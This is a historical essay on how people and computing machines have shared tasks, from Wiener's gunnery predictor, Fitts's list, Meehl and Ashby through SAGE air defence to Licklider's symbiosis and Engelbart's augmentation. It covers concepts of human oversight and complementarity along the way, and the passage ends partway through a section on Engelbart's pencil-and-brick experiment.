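# Combining Human Judgement and Machine Computation: A History, with Lessons for Law and Robotics

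## What it means to combine human judgement with machine computation

Since the 1940s, engineers and computer scientists have built systems in which a person and a computing machine share a task. Anti-aircraft gunners, doctors with diagnostic programs, chess players, judges and robot operators have all used such systems. Some builders hoped that the person and machine together would do better than either alone. Others did not trust the machine, or thought that a person ought to make certain decisions however good the machine became. People often confuse these motives, although a system can satisfy one and fail another.

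### Judgement and computation

In 1950 a "computer" could still be a person who did calculations for a living. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing explained the digital computer by describing such a person, who has a book of rules, as much paper as the job needs, and "no authority to deviate" from the rules in any detail. Computation in this sense means carrying out steps that are fixed in advance. Machine learning fits this definition less neatly because a training procedure produces most of the rules, but running a trained model still means doing arithmetic.

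Judgement is harder to define. In *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (2018), the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb treat AI as an improvement in prediction and use "judgment" to mean determining what each possible outcome would be worth. In *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), they apply the term to decisions whose objective nobody can write as code. The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, in *Reckoning and Judgment*, calls what computers do "reckoning" and reserves "judgment" for deliberation that rests on ethical commitment and responsible action. Joseph Weizenbaum drew a related distinction in his 1976 book. According to *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a short summary of the book by Just Tech, he held that a programmer can ultimately reduce deciding to a procedure, while choosing depends on judgement and involves things like emotion.

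A parent is driving a carsick child to see the grandparents, and a mountain road would save twelve minutes. The navigation app uses computation to find that road among thousands of possible routes, while the parent uses judgement to decide whether saving twelve minutes is worth the bends. The app has no information about the child's carsickness. A programmer could add a setting for carsick passengers, which would turn one small piece of judgement into a rule. Programmers often do this, so the boundary between judgement and computation keeps moving.

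The same navigation app can automate a task or augment the person doing it. If the parent follows every spoken direction, the app has automated the choice of route, because a machine now does a task that a person used to do. If the parent studies the traffic map and then picks a road, the app has augmented the parent, who still chooses the route but chooses it better.

### In the loop, on the loop, or only setting the goal

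Suppose the app finds a quicker road halfway through the trip. If it shows the new route and waits for a tap, the driver is *in the loop*, because nothing changes without a person's approval. If it switches the route by itself and shows a notice with a cancel button, the driver is *on the loop*, watching a machine that acts unless somebody stops it. A passenger in a driverless taxi who gives an address and then reads a book has only set the goal. *Supervisory control*, a term from engineering, also requires the person to watch the machine work and step in when necessary.

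Engineers often arrange such cases on a scale of *levels of automation*, which runs from a person doing everything to a machine acting without informing anyone. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, tie the level to risk. They would let a machine do data entry alone and propose content moderation decisions under supervision, but with a surgical robot they would leave the decision to people.

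A single scale, though, makes every gain in automation look like a loss of control. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman rejects that trade-off and treats automation and human control as two separate dimensions (Tong, 2026, *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*). A digital camera, for example, measures light and stabilises the image automatically, but the photographer keeps immediate control over the picture. The labels can also overstate the human's role. A driver who taps "accept" without looking is formally in the loop, but the tap does not change where the car goes.

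### Complementarity in a hundred cases

*Complementarity* means that a person and a machine together do better than either does alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, define it by losses, so the pair's error must be lower than either partner's error alone. This is a stricter test than augmentation. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) makes the same distinction, and counts as augmentation any case where a person with a machine does better than the unaided person, even if the machine alone would have done better still.

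Take a hundred yes/no cases, such as scans that either do or do not show a torn ligament. The person answers 80 of them correctly and the machine 85. Those two totals leave open how far the mistakes overlap, and everything interesting depends on the overlap. Let it be this:

| | Machine right | Machine wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person right** | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| **Person wrong** | 15 | 5 | 20 |
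| **Total** | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The two agree on 75 cases, and both are wrong on 5 of those. If the pair always accepts a shared answer, it will get those 5 wrong. They disagree on the other 25, and because the answer can only be yes or no, exactly one of them is right each time.

Always following the machine gives 70 + 15 = 85. Choosing the right partner every time gives 70 + 25 = 95. Tossing a coin over each disagreement gives 70 + 12.5 = 82.5 on average, halfway between the two partners' scores. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) derive this halfway score as the general result of a random tie-break in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* So a pair that settles its disagreements at random does worse than its better member. To beat the machine, this pair must settle more than 15 of the 25 disagreements correctly.

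In practice the person usually has the last word, so it helps to count overrides, meaning the cases where the person rejects the machine's answer. Say the person overrides the machine on *n* of the 25 disagreements and is right on *r* of them. Each correct override gains a case that the machine would have lost, and each mistaken one throws away a case that the machine had right. The final score is therefore

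85 + *r* − (*n* − *r*) = 85 + 2*r* − *n*.

Suppose a machine alone decides 85 cases correctly. If a person overrides it in eight cases and is right in five of them, the pair decides 87 correctly. If the person overrides it in twelve cases and is still right in only five, the total falls to 83. The pair does better than the machine alone exactly when more than half of the overrides are right.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove this in general form. Their condition, which they call Human Correction, is that the machine is wrong more often than right in the cases where the final decision follows the person against it. If the machine is the more accurate partner and the pair keeps every answer on which both agree, Human Correction is necessary and sufficient for complementarity. If the person is the more accurate partner,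 the corresponding condition is that the person is wrong more often than right in the cases where the final decision follows the machine instead.

The more often the partners err on the same cases, the less they can gain from being combined. If the person is right on 80 of 100 cases and the machine is right on those same 80 plus 5 more, then choosing the correct answer whenever either partner has it gives only 85. If they never erred on the same case, it would give 100. Guo and colleagues express the overlap as a correlation between errors, and they argue that above some threshold no rule based on the partners' answers and stated confidence can beat the better partner. Their simple formula for that threshold is of little help here because they offer it for partners not much better than chance. For scores of 80 and 85 it gives a threshold of 3.15, and a correlation cannot exceed 1. The general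 point about shared errors does not depend on the formula.

A meta-analysis of 106 experiments, cited in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, found that on average real pairs did worse than the better partner alone. Someone can apply the test only afterwards, once the correct answers are known, so it can't guide a doctor reading the next scan. Ferrario and colleagues add that a very inaccurate pair passes if both partners are even less accurate, and that a good overall score can hide errors that fall mostly on one group of people. The test also covers only judgements that can be checked against an answer key, so it can't assess the parent's decision about the mountain road.

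### What a person needs in order to control a machine

A human and a machine can achieve a high joint score without anyone being in charge. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues from computer science, law, psychology and philosophy asked what a person overseeing an AI system needs in order to reduce its risks. They argue that the person's oversight is effective if and only if four conditions are met.

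*Causal power* is the power to change the outcome. A worker beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while an admissions officer may only need to be able to disregard the software's ranking of applicants. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or an office that ignores objections by default.

*Epistemic access* means that the person knows enough about what the machine is doing, what risks it poses and what an intervention would achieve. The person can be ignorant of much else.

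*Self-control* means being able to decide on an action and carry it through, and it includes attention. If watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, the oversight fails, even if the stop button and displays are perfect. Time also matters, though it is not a separate condition. A few seconds' warning can be too short for the person to understand the situation, and an override available for only a split second gives them no real power.

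An overseer with *fitting intentions* is willing to use what the other conditions provide. In an extreme case of failure, a racist overseer marks down applicants of colour whom the system had ranked highly. Less extreme failures are probably more common. A hiring manager whose job is to find the best candidates may not want to correct an unfair shortlist, and an employee who must file a report after every override may let a bad output pass.

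These conditions come from conceptual argument, and Sterz and colleagues say it will take much empirical research to work out which practical measures serve which condition. They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, so a university and a factory need to meet each condition to different extents. The list usefully shifts attention from the machine to the job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) makes this shift by linking the conditions to ordinary features of work, such as whether the task is stimulating, whether the overseer has autonomy and whether the contribution feels meaningful.

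*Meaningful human control* is a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons. Such control requires that a machine's actions respond to human reasons, and that others can trace those actions to a person who understood the machine and could affect what it did. That person might be the operator, a designer or a commander. Liu and Xu note that the phrase still has no universally accepted definition.

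### Better results and human control can come apart

The procedure for the hundred scans could be changed so that the person and the machine each enter an answer and a degree of confidence, and a program picks between them. If the program settles 20 of the 25 disagreements correctly, the pair scores 90, which is higher than either partner's own score. The person's answers improve the results, since the machine alone would score 85. But the person cannot stop a wrong answer from going out, and may never learn what the machine proposed.

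Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the machine draws up a shortlist of answers that contains the correct one with at least a preset probability. If the list has one entry, that answer takes effect without human involvement. If it has several, a person chooses among them. For certain tasks, accuracy rose when the person had to choose from the list. But under that restriction, a person who sees that the list omits the right answer cannot choose it.

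A person can just as easily have control without improving the results. If they override six of the machine's answers and are right about three, six outcomes change but the score stays at the machine's 85. Overriding all 25 lowers it to 80.

Campagner and colleagues report a real case with very similar numbers. Twelve radiologists read knee MRI scans, gave their answers, saw the output of a simulated AI system and then gave a final answer, over which they had full authority. The radiologists alone were right 76% of the time and the system 80%, while the radiologists' final answers were right 77% of the time. By the study's counts, the radiologists and the system disagreed 507 times; the radiologists kept their own answer 440 times and were right in 202 of those, a little under half. If they had chosen the right answer whenever either they or the system had it, they would have been right about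 95% of the time. Because the experimenters simulated the system, the result is limited evidence about any actual product, but it does show how experienced doctors used their authority over the final answer.

Whether 77% under a doctor's authority is worse than 80% without it depends on why the doctor is there. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people overseeing a drone that crashed, found that participants with no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. It concludes that overseers meant to prevent ethically undesirable outcomes need knowledge and a real ability to intervene, while both may matter less for overseers meant only to raise performance. People also hand over control for reasons unrelated to accuracy. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, by Agrawal and colleagues, shows that people will delegate some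 decisions to a machine even when their own input would have improved the result.

A lasting disagreement over whether the machine should be a tool or a colleague underlies the question of control. Tong traces this disagreement to two founding texts of the 1960s, Licklider's on symbiosis and Engelbart's on augmentation. Shneiderman wants designers to stop describing machines as teammates and build "supertools". Xu (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, accepts the machine as a potential collaborator, but only if people keep the leading role and the final decision.

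## Gunnery, cybernetics and air defence, 1940–1959

### The pilot and the gunner

During the Second World War an anti-aircraft shell could take many seconds to reach a bomber, so the gunner had to aim at where the bomber would be when the shell arrived. Geometry could give that position if the pilot flew straight, but pilots under fire swerved. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a machine that would predict the path of a swerving plane.

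They reasoned that evasive flying is less random than it looks, because a heavy aircraft can turn only so sharply and a frightened pilot tends to fall into habits. Their calculation treated the pilot and the bomber as a single mechanism. The predictor was meant to smooth out measurement errors in the bomber's recent track, then use the statistics of earlier tracks to calculate where the bomber would most likely be when the shell arrived.

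Wiener described the gunner in the same way. A gunner sees a gap between the gunsight and the target, moves the gun to close it, and then sees a new gap. Engineers call this *feedback*, because the result of one action comes back as information for the next. The pilot also uses feedback, swerving in response to the shells, so the gunner and pilot form one loop.

The predictor never went into service, but Wiener made feedback the centre of *Cybernetics* (1948), his book on control and communication in animals and machines. The idea had practical appeal because it let engineers describe both a person and a motor as parts that take in an error and put out a correction, and then ask which parts of the loop needed a person. This description leaves out why the gunner is shooting at the bomber, and Wiener returned to questions of purpose after the war.

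### Fitts's list

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues published *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, a report on how to share the work of air traffic control between people and equipment. It contains a list, still famous among engineers, of what each does better:

| People do better | Machines do better |
|---|---|
| Noticing very faint sights and sounds | Reacting quickly and applying force smoothly |
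| Recognising patterns of light or sound | Repeating routine tasks |
| Improvising | Doing many different things at once |
| Storing a lot for a long time and recalling the relevant part | Storing something briefly and then erasing it completely |
| Reasoning from cases to a general rule | Reasoning from rules to a conclusion, including calculation |
| Exercising judgement | |

A design method follows from the list. The engineer breaks a job into small functions and uses the list to assign each one to a person or a machine, whichever is better at it. In air traffic control, the machine would calculate when two aircraft will reach the same point, and a person would deal with a pilot who sounds confused on the radio.

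An obvious objection to Fitts's list is that machines keep acquiring abilities it credited to people. Rating people above machines for long-term memory made sense at the time. According to Lincoln Laboratory's history of its early work, MIT's advanced Whirlwind computer had five words of random-access memory at one point in its construction. Today a phone can store a library's worth of books, and software recognises faces and infers rules from examples. Fitts's team had partly guarded against this objection by comparing people with the machines of their day, but engineers who copied the list into later textbooks were not always as careful.

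A deeper problem is that the method compares only how well people and machines perform. Every improvement in the machine is then a reason to hand over another function, even one for which a person ought to be accountable.

### Meehl and the broken leg

Fitts's team assigned judgement to people. Three years later, the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), which cast doubt on that choice for at least one kind of judgement, predicting what somebody will do.

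Meehl compared two ways of turning information about a person into a prediction. In the clinical method, an expert weighs the information in their head. In the statistical method, a formula or table combines it the same way every time. He found about twenty studies that had tried both, on questions such as whether a prisoner would break parole or a student would get good grades. In all but one, the statistical method did about as well as the experts or better.

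One likely reason the formulas predicted better is that they are consistent. An expert who has just been fooled by a charming prisoner may be harsher on the next one, while a formula always gives the same facts the same weight. Experts are still useful, because somebody has to notice that a patient is withdrawn before a formula can use that fact, and somebody has to decide how much risk of a broken parole is acceptable. In the terms that Agrawal and colleagues use, Meehl's formulas were better at prediction, but the comparison did not cover deciding what the outcomes are worth.

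Meehl also described a case where the expert should overrule the formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then we learn he has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't account for broken legs, because they are too rare to show up in the data, so anybody sensible will ignore it and predict that he will stay at home.

The hard part is judging which new facts count as broken legs. As the hundred scans showed, overrides improve the score only if more than half of them are right. To justify overriding a sound 90% prediction, a new fact has to bring the chance below 50%. A broken leg does that, but the professor looking a bit tired at lunch probably doesn't. Meehl worried that clinicians would find broken legs everywhere, and judges now face the same question of whether a fact is strong enough when they depart from risk scores. William Grove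 and colleagues pooled a much larger set of studies in a 2000 meta-analysis, and the mechanical methods still did better on average, though not in every study.

### Ashby's amplifier

The British psychiatrist Ross Ashby wanted a machine for problems that no expert could solve, whereas Meehl had compared formulas with experts at a job the experts already did. In *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) drew an analogy with physical strength. People gained more power by learning to direct sources outside their own bodies than the Romans could have gained by breeding stronger slaves. Ashby proposed to amplify intelligence in the same way.

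Ashby first argued that solving a problem means selecting from possible answers. Answers are easy to produce. A child doodling at random could write down a correct equation in trigonometry, and Ashby calculated that molecular collisions in a cubic centimetre of air produce one such equation, in a suitable code, more than a hundred thousand times a second. A child who learns mathematics stops writing the wrong equations, and on this view a genius is someone who is very good at rejecting wrong answers.

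The second step was to measure selection. If a person picks one option out of *N*, and each yes-or-no answer halves the options that remain, the number of answers needed is

log₂ *N*.

Each answer is one *bit*. Picking one option out of two takes one bit, and picking one out of a million takes about 20, because halving a million 20 times leaves roughly one.

Ashby's example is a man who needs a plumber and knows only two, Brown and Green. He chooses Green, which is a one-bit selection. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the telephone directory, a selection of 15.6 bits. Both have selected the same plumber, but the secretary selected from far more possibilities. The man's one-bit selection led to one of 15.6 bits, which is what Ashby meant by amplification. The example also shows a limit of the measure, which counts only how many options were ruled out. Looking up a telephone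 number rules out a great many but takes little intelligence.

The machine works in two stages, like the man and his secretary. The designer builds a device that comes to rest only when some condition holds, and connects it to whatever needs changing. The device then forces changes until the condition holds. Ashby had already built a small one, the Homeostat, with four connected boxes and four needles. If a bystander scrambled the settings, the machine would try others from a random stock of about 300,000 combinations until all four needles settled in the middle. Ashby had not worked out in advance which combinations would bring them there.

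Krippendorff illustrates the difference with chess in *Intelligence Amplification*, a short dictionary entry. If the programmer lists every good move, the computer can play no better than the programmer. But if the computer can generate moves, choose among them and remember what worked, it may become better than the programmer, who need not know the alternatives.

Ashby hoped to use such a machine on the economy. The people in charge might ask for fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and at least £500 a year for every family. The machine would then search for a stable arrangement of society that met all three conditions.

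Ashby knew the search might never finish. If a problem has a thousand parts with a hundred possible settings each, there are 100¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, far too many for any computer to try. But if each part can be set correctly without regard to the others, there are only 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 settings to try, which takes a little over a day at one per second. The fastest search halves the options at each step, but this requires a question that separates good options from bad ones. A machine that can only try options one at a time would need about half a million attempts, on average, to find the right one in a million. Real problems fall somewhere between these extremes. Ashby thought that social and economic systems often break into nearly separate parts, but he admitted that nobody had properly explored this. Jobs, crime and family income all affect one another, so problems involving them may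 be hard to divide this way.

### Does the person still control the result?

In Ashby's design, the person chooses the goal and the machine then works "without further reference to the designer". This gives the person real control, because a different goal would give a different result, but the control is incomplete. A government could meet all three of Ashby's conditions by conscripting the unemployed, imposing a curfew and printing money until £500 buys a loaf of bread. Nobody would have chosen this outcome, but the conditions allow it. A wider search makes the problem worse, because it reaches more arrangements that the designer never thought to forbid.

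This worried Wiener. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) and later writings, he warned against giving machines purposes that they would carry out literally. He liked to cite "The Monkey's Paw", a story in which a couple use a magic charm to wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death. In a 1960 article he added that if a machine acts so fast that people learn what it is doing only after it has finished, they cannot step in to correct the purpose they gave it.

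Ashby suggested searching in a model of the economy instead of the economy itself, because a model can run through the possibilities much faster. This is also a partial remedy, since it would give people time to look at the proposed arrangement, notice the curfew and refuse. Without a model, the machine would have to try each arrangement on a real country. In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, the model gives the overseer epistemic access and causal power, provided that somebody examines the answer before putting it into effect and understands it well enough to object.

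### One track through SAGE

While Ashby was writing about an imaginary economic machine, the United States was building a machine for air defence. The Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, and American radar crews were still tracking aircraft largely by hand, which could be too slow for fast bombers. *BUIC III System Analysis* (1968) describes how one man watched the radar display and called out an aircraft's distance and direction, while another marked its position on a large vertical board.

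The replacement was SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment). Its computers grew out of Whirlwind, which MIT had begun as a flight simulator, and the first centre opened in July 1958. *Sage*, a paper by three of the system's engineers (Everett, Zraket and Bennington), describes a division of work much like the one Fitts's list would suggest. The computer stored, calculated and transmitted, while people identified aircraft and committed weapons. People also read certain patterns, and according to the paper did so faster than "any of our present computers".

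Suppose a bomber approaches the coast. A radar picks up its echo. Equipment at the radar site turns the echo into digital pulses and sends them down a telephone line to a direction centre, a four-storey concrete building with more than a hundred operators. A computer there combines the reports of many radars into one map and follows each aircraft across it.

The first human decisions are about what is on the map. Operators in the air surveillance room monitor the tracks, and some start new ones by aiming a *light gun* at a blip on the screen. The gun detects the blip's light, which lets the computer work out which blip the operator has selected.

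The next step was to identify the aircraft. IBM's *Introduction to AN/FSQ-7 Combat Direction Central and AN/FSQ-8 Combat Control Central* (1959), a manual for the SAGE computers, describes a process that was partly automatic. Some aircraft identified themselves by radio signal. For others, the computer compared the track with the flight plans on file and alerted staff whenever an aircraft left its assigned course. If a track remained unexplained, operators in the identification room decided whether to call it hostile.

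In an Air Force film shown at the start of the 1998 museum talk *Vigilance and Vacuum Tubes* by Earnest, Wong and Edwards, two senior officers judge how serious the threat is and assign the track to a weapons director. He decides to send fighters and picks an intercept director to control them.

Odle (2022), in *Serving on a SAGE Combat Crew*, recalls doing this last job in Minnesota. He chose the type of attack, the height and the speed, and a technician beside him entered them with buttons. Then he aimed his light gun at the target and squeezed the trigger. The computer calculated the interception and sent its instructions directly to the fighter's autopilot. "In essence I would be flying the airplanes", Odle writes, while the pilots looked for the target on their own radar. Because this required very little talking, a Soviet crew had less to overhear or jam, and one controller could handle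 several fighters.

When the pilot could see enough on his own radar to do without the computer's instructions, he said "Judy" and took back control of the aircraft. From then on he was responsible for the attack and for avoiding collisions. If he had not said "Judy" by six miles from the target, the controller told him to break off and attack again from behind. This handover was better than those in many later systems because both men knew who was in charge and what to do if the pilot wasn't ready.

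In wartime the fighters would have carried nuclear missiles, and the Air Force deliberately slowed the procedure for using them. Crew members had to authenticate one message from headquarters before the armed fighters could take off, and another before the pilots could use the weapons. The codes were in a safe with two combinations, and no one person knew both. After an attack, the pilots reported to the centre so that it could decide whether to send more fighters.

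People were therefore in the loop at each step that committed a weapon, but they saw the battle only as the computer presented it. Everett and colleagues considered the computer's ability to summarise and filter the situation for each operator one of its main advantages. Over a hundred people would otherwise have faced far more data than they could read, but the filtering also left each operator little chance of correcting an error in something the computer did not display.

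Listing the decisions left to people also did not guarantee that the system would act only when someone decided it should. Les Earnest, an engineer who worked on SAGE's weapons, described a near miss with the Bomarc, an unmanned anti-aircraft missile. Crews could switch a missile site to "test" and send practice firing commands to check the electronics. If they then switched back to "operate" without first resetting each missile, all the missiles would rise and fire. Nobody had intended the switch to be able to launch missiles, and the fault was found only because one of Earnest's colleagues read the design very closely. Boeing quickly fixed it.

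### What SAGE proved

In 1950, the physicist George Valley asked computer manufacturers for a machine that could keep up with live radar, and they thought he was a crackpot. Most computers of the time ran a scientific calculation and gave the answer at the end. By the end of the decade, SAGE had shown that many people could work with one computer at the same time on a situation that was still changing.

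The screens redrew every two and a half seconds. An operator could choose which aircraft to display, ask the computer for a special picture, or point at something with the light gun. A second, smaller screen could show him why the computer had rejected his last command. Each centre had two identical computers, so one could take over from the other. Lincoln Laboratory reports that both were down together for less than four hours a year on average.

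SAGE cost more than the Manhattan Project, according to *The SAGE Story*, published by MITRE, the company that took over the system's engineering. The lessons of SAGE spread quickly, along with the programmers who had learned them. Volmar (2019), in *The Computer in the Garbage Can*, counts nearly two dozen command systems that the Air Force began in the late 1950s, most of them descended from SAGE in some way. The consoles were still built around fixed military jobs, and in 1960 J. C. R. Licklider complained that people in such "semi-automatic" systems mainly did whatever engineers had failed to automate.

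SAGE never faced a real attack, so the evidence on whether it could have stopped one comes from exercises, and it is mixed. In the first series of full trials with a prototype around Boston, which ended in January 1956, 62 fighters went up against 50 bombers, but only 24 of the fighters made a successful interception. According to Lincoln Laboratory, the success rate was almost 100% by 1957, as long as there were not more interceptions than the system could direct. That limit matters because a Soviet commander would have had every reason to send more bombers than the system could handle.

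Odle remembers a later exercise, with jamming and a thunderstorm over one of the airfields, in which the defenders reportedly stopped 99% of the attackers, though he has no idea how well he did himself. But the historian Paul Edwards said in the 1998 talk that SAGE was easy to jam, that many of its tests had been fudged, and that it probably would not have worked. He also pointed out that the best defence in the history of air warfare, in the Battle of Britain, had shot down about 10% of the attacking planes. Stopping even 90% of nuclear bombers might not have been enough, since half a dozen getting through would have been a catastrophe.

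I would trust neither the 99% nor the word "fudged" very far without the test records.

 

By the time SAGE was complete in 1963, the main threat had moved from bombers to missiles, which it could not counter. Earnest called it "a marvelous technological solution to the wrong problem". Some centres stayed in service until the early 1980s, their crews watching for an attack the system had never faced. The Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense* includes small plastic covers from unused button positions on the consoles. Operators had written on the backs in pencil "I can't stand it" and "Don't you feel useless".

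## Licklider's symbiosis and Engelbart's augmentation, 1960–1976

### How one psychologist spent his time

In the spring and summer of 1957, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider logged how he spent his working hours. Factories had long timed assembly-line workers, but he could find no such study of scientists, so he made one with himself as the only subject. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960), he reported that he had spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think.

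Licklider once needed to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise. No two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way, so he spent several hours converting their figures. Once the figures were comparable, he saw the answer in a few seconds. He also tended to choose problems whose clerical work he could manage.

If a computer had done all of that 85% instantly, Licklider would have finished the same work in 15% of the time, nearly seven times as fast. If it had made the clerical work only ten times faster, he would have needed 15% + 8.5% = 23.5% of the time, making him about four times as fast. Both figures leave out the time he would have spent telling the computer what to do and checking the results. The log is weak evidence about anyone else. Licklider called his sample inadequate, and he hoped he was not typical but feared he was.

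### Partners instead of leftovers

Licklider took the word "symbiosis" from biology. A fig tree cannot reproduce unless a certain insect pollinates it, and the insect depends on the tree for food because its larva lives and feeds inside the flowers.

Licklider thought no existing combination of person and computer came close to this. A crane or a telescope extends a person's arm or eye, but the person does all the directing. In the semi-automatic military systems, the people doing the jobs left over from automation helped the machine more than it helped them. He suggested calling these systems "humanly extended machines". A supermarket self-checkout attendant, who checks ages and clears error messages, has a job of this kind.

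Licklider wanted a computer to help him work out what the problem was. The computers of 1960 needed a program that covered every alternative in advance, and the work stopped if something unforeseen came up. That was fine for payroll, but a scientist often discovers the right question only by trying a few wrong ones, and Licklider wanted the computer to help with those attempts.

Licklider also wanted the computer to respond fast enough to help with decisions as events unfolded. He imagined a commander trying to direct a battle with the computing service of the day. The commander formulates the problem one day and spends the next with a programmer. The following week, the computer takes 5 minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to run it. It then prints 20 feet of numbers that only suggest a tactic to test by simulation, long after the battle has ended.

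### Who does what

In the partnership Licklider described, people set the goals, form hypotheses, ask questions, choose the criteria and judge the results. The computer turns hypotheses into models, tests the models against data, runs simulations and draws graphs.

A doctor might suspect that a fever is spreading through drinking water. She tells the computer roughly which records matter. It finds them, presents the selection for her approval and plots the cases against the town's wells. She notices a cluster close to a dairy and far from any well, so she asks about milk instead. She makes every choice about the direction of the inquiry, even though the computer does nearly all the work.

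Licklider compared the abilities of people and machines much as Fitts's list does. But Fitts's method assigns each function permanently to one side, whereas Licklider's partners take turns every few minutes. He also expected some of their contributions to be inseparable, as when a person and a computer both recall relevant precedents and the computer then proposes what the person already had in mind. The computer could evaluate simple courses of action when it had enough statistics, and could attempt some diagnosis, though with a "clearly secondary status".

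People would also handle the very rare situations. Licklider pointed out that the probabilities of many unlikely events can add up to something "much too large to neglect". Suppose a system can meet 1,000 unrelated kinds of trouble, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring on a given day. The chance that at least one occurs is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095,

or roughly one day in ten. A programmer could reasonably ignore any one of these troubles, but a programmer who ignored them all would leave the system stuck about three times a month. Meehl's broken leg is a case of this sort, and Licklider did not explain how his operators would avoid seeing one everywhere.

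### What engineers still had to build

Almost none of the necessary equipment existed. A large computer was far too fast and expensive to sit idle while one person thought, so Licklider wanted to divide its time among many users. He expected that within 10 or 15 years there would be "thinking centers" that combined a library with a computer and were connected by wire to one another and to their users.

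Memory was another obstacle. Storing even a good part of the technical literature would take billions of bits and, at the prices of the day, billions of dollars, so Licklider proposed leaving most of it in books. He liked Edward Fredkin's "trie" for storing the rest. It stores names so that the computer finds them letter by letter. If a search for "Egan, J. P." fails, the user is only a step or two from "Egan, James".

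Licklider thought language might be the most serious difficulty. People give one another goals, but they had to give computers every step. Somebody driving from Boston to Los Angeles keeps reducing the remaining distance without writing out the whole route beforehand. He saw two ways to let people instruct computers more naturally. Programmers could write software that works out how to reach a goal, or they could give the user a stock of small routines to call by name and string together like words. He thought the second approach was simpler and unduly neglected. It also partly avoids Wiener's worry about machines that carry out a badly stated purpose, because the user chooses each routine and can stop when a result looks wrong.

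Finally, most users could communicate with a computer only through something like an electric typewriter. Licklider wanted a desk surface on which a person could sketch a rough graph and have the computer redraw it accurately. He also wanted computers to understand speech, since a general could not be expected to leave a battle to learn to type. He reported that several organisations would willingly try to build, within five years, a system that recognised 2,000 words spoken clearly and without an unusual accent.

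### Ten years or five hundred

Licklider was content to concede the distant future to machines working alone. He wrote that symbiosis was probably not the final form of complex technological systems, and that machines might in time outdo the human brain at most tasks then thought to be exclusively human. A program for proving geometry theorems already worked at about the pace of Brooklyn high-school students and made similar mistakes.

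In the meantime, he argued, people and computers working together would make the main intellectual advances. An Air Force study group had guessed that machines would not do much thinking of military importance on their own before 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop symbiosis and 15 to use it. "The 15 may be 10 or 500", he added, but those years should be the most creative in human history.

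Licklider put a time limit even on the human role of setting goals, which people would do "of course, at least in the early years". He wanted people involved because he expected a person and a machine to think better together than the machine would alone, and that reason no longer applies once the machine does better by itself. A court that wants a person to be accountable for a criminal sentence has a different reason for involving people, one he does not give in his paper.

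Licklider's standard of success was also fairly easy to meet. He predicted that the partnership would be much more effective than a person alone, which is augmentation and not complementarity. The distinction hardly mattered in 1960, because a computer alone could do so little of a scientist's work, but it matters more as computers improve.

### Engelbart changes the whole system

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California, wanted to improve how people handle complicated problems. According to the Doug Engelbart Institute, in 1951 he imagined people exploring a vast space of information through display screens. *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, a 1963 version of his ideas, listed diplomats, scientists and attorneys among the people he hoped to help, whether their problems lasted twenty minutes or twenty years.

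Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, began with the observation that everybody is augmented already. Somebody with a normal brain and body who grew up without cars or telephones could not drive through traffic or call a meeting, because those abilities depend on four things besides the person:

- *artifacts*, such as pencils, cars and computers
- *language*, including the concepts a person uses to divide up the world
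- *methodology*, meaning procedures and strategies
- *training* in using the other three.

Engelbart called the whole combination H-LAM/T, for a Human using Language, Artifacts and Methodology in which the person is Trained, but the name never caught on.

To explain why artifacts, methods, language and training have to change together, Engelbart described an imaginary typewriter. Its owner could run a pen-like reader over old text, and the machine would retype the words wherever they were needed, as we now do with copy and paste. Somebody who still writes from the first sentence to the last will save a little typing. But somebody else might start writing thoughts down in any order, because they are now easy to rearrange. It then becomes worth keeping a file of reusable passages, and the writer needs names for the kinds of passage and some practice in finding them.

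Engelbart thought the market would bring such changes slowly. Manufacturers would sell slightly better typewriters, and customers would want a more radical machine only after they had adjusted their habits a little. A research group could change everything at once and show others the results. He admitted that no existing theory could evaluate the whole system, so the group would have to experiment. But if a group changes its tools, methods and training together and then does better, it is hard to tell which change helped, and Engelbart did not solve this problem.

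Engelbart at first rejected the phrase "intelligence amplifier", which he traced to Ashby, but later accepted it. He thought the greater intelligence belonged to the person and the tools together, and that the individual became no cleverer. He also thought the earlier work on a problem should build the person's understanding until they could take the key step themselves, whereas Ashby hoped a machine would find the answer by itself. By Engelbart's standard, a lawyer who receives a perfect argument from a machine but cannot follow it has gained very little.

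### The pencil and the brick

Engelbart suspected that the physical means of writing shape both a culture's language and how well its people can think. Testing this by inventing better tools would take years, so he and his colleagues made an existing tool worse by tying a pencil to a brick. They then compared writing with it to typing and ordinary handwriting.

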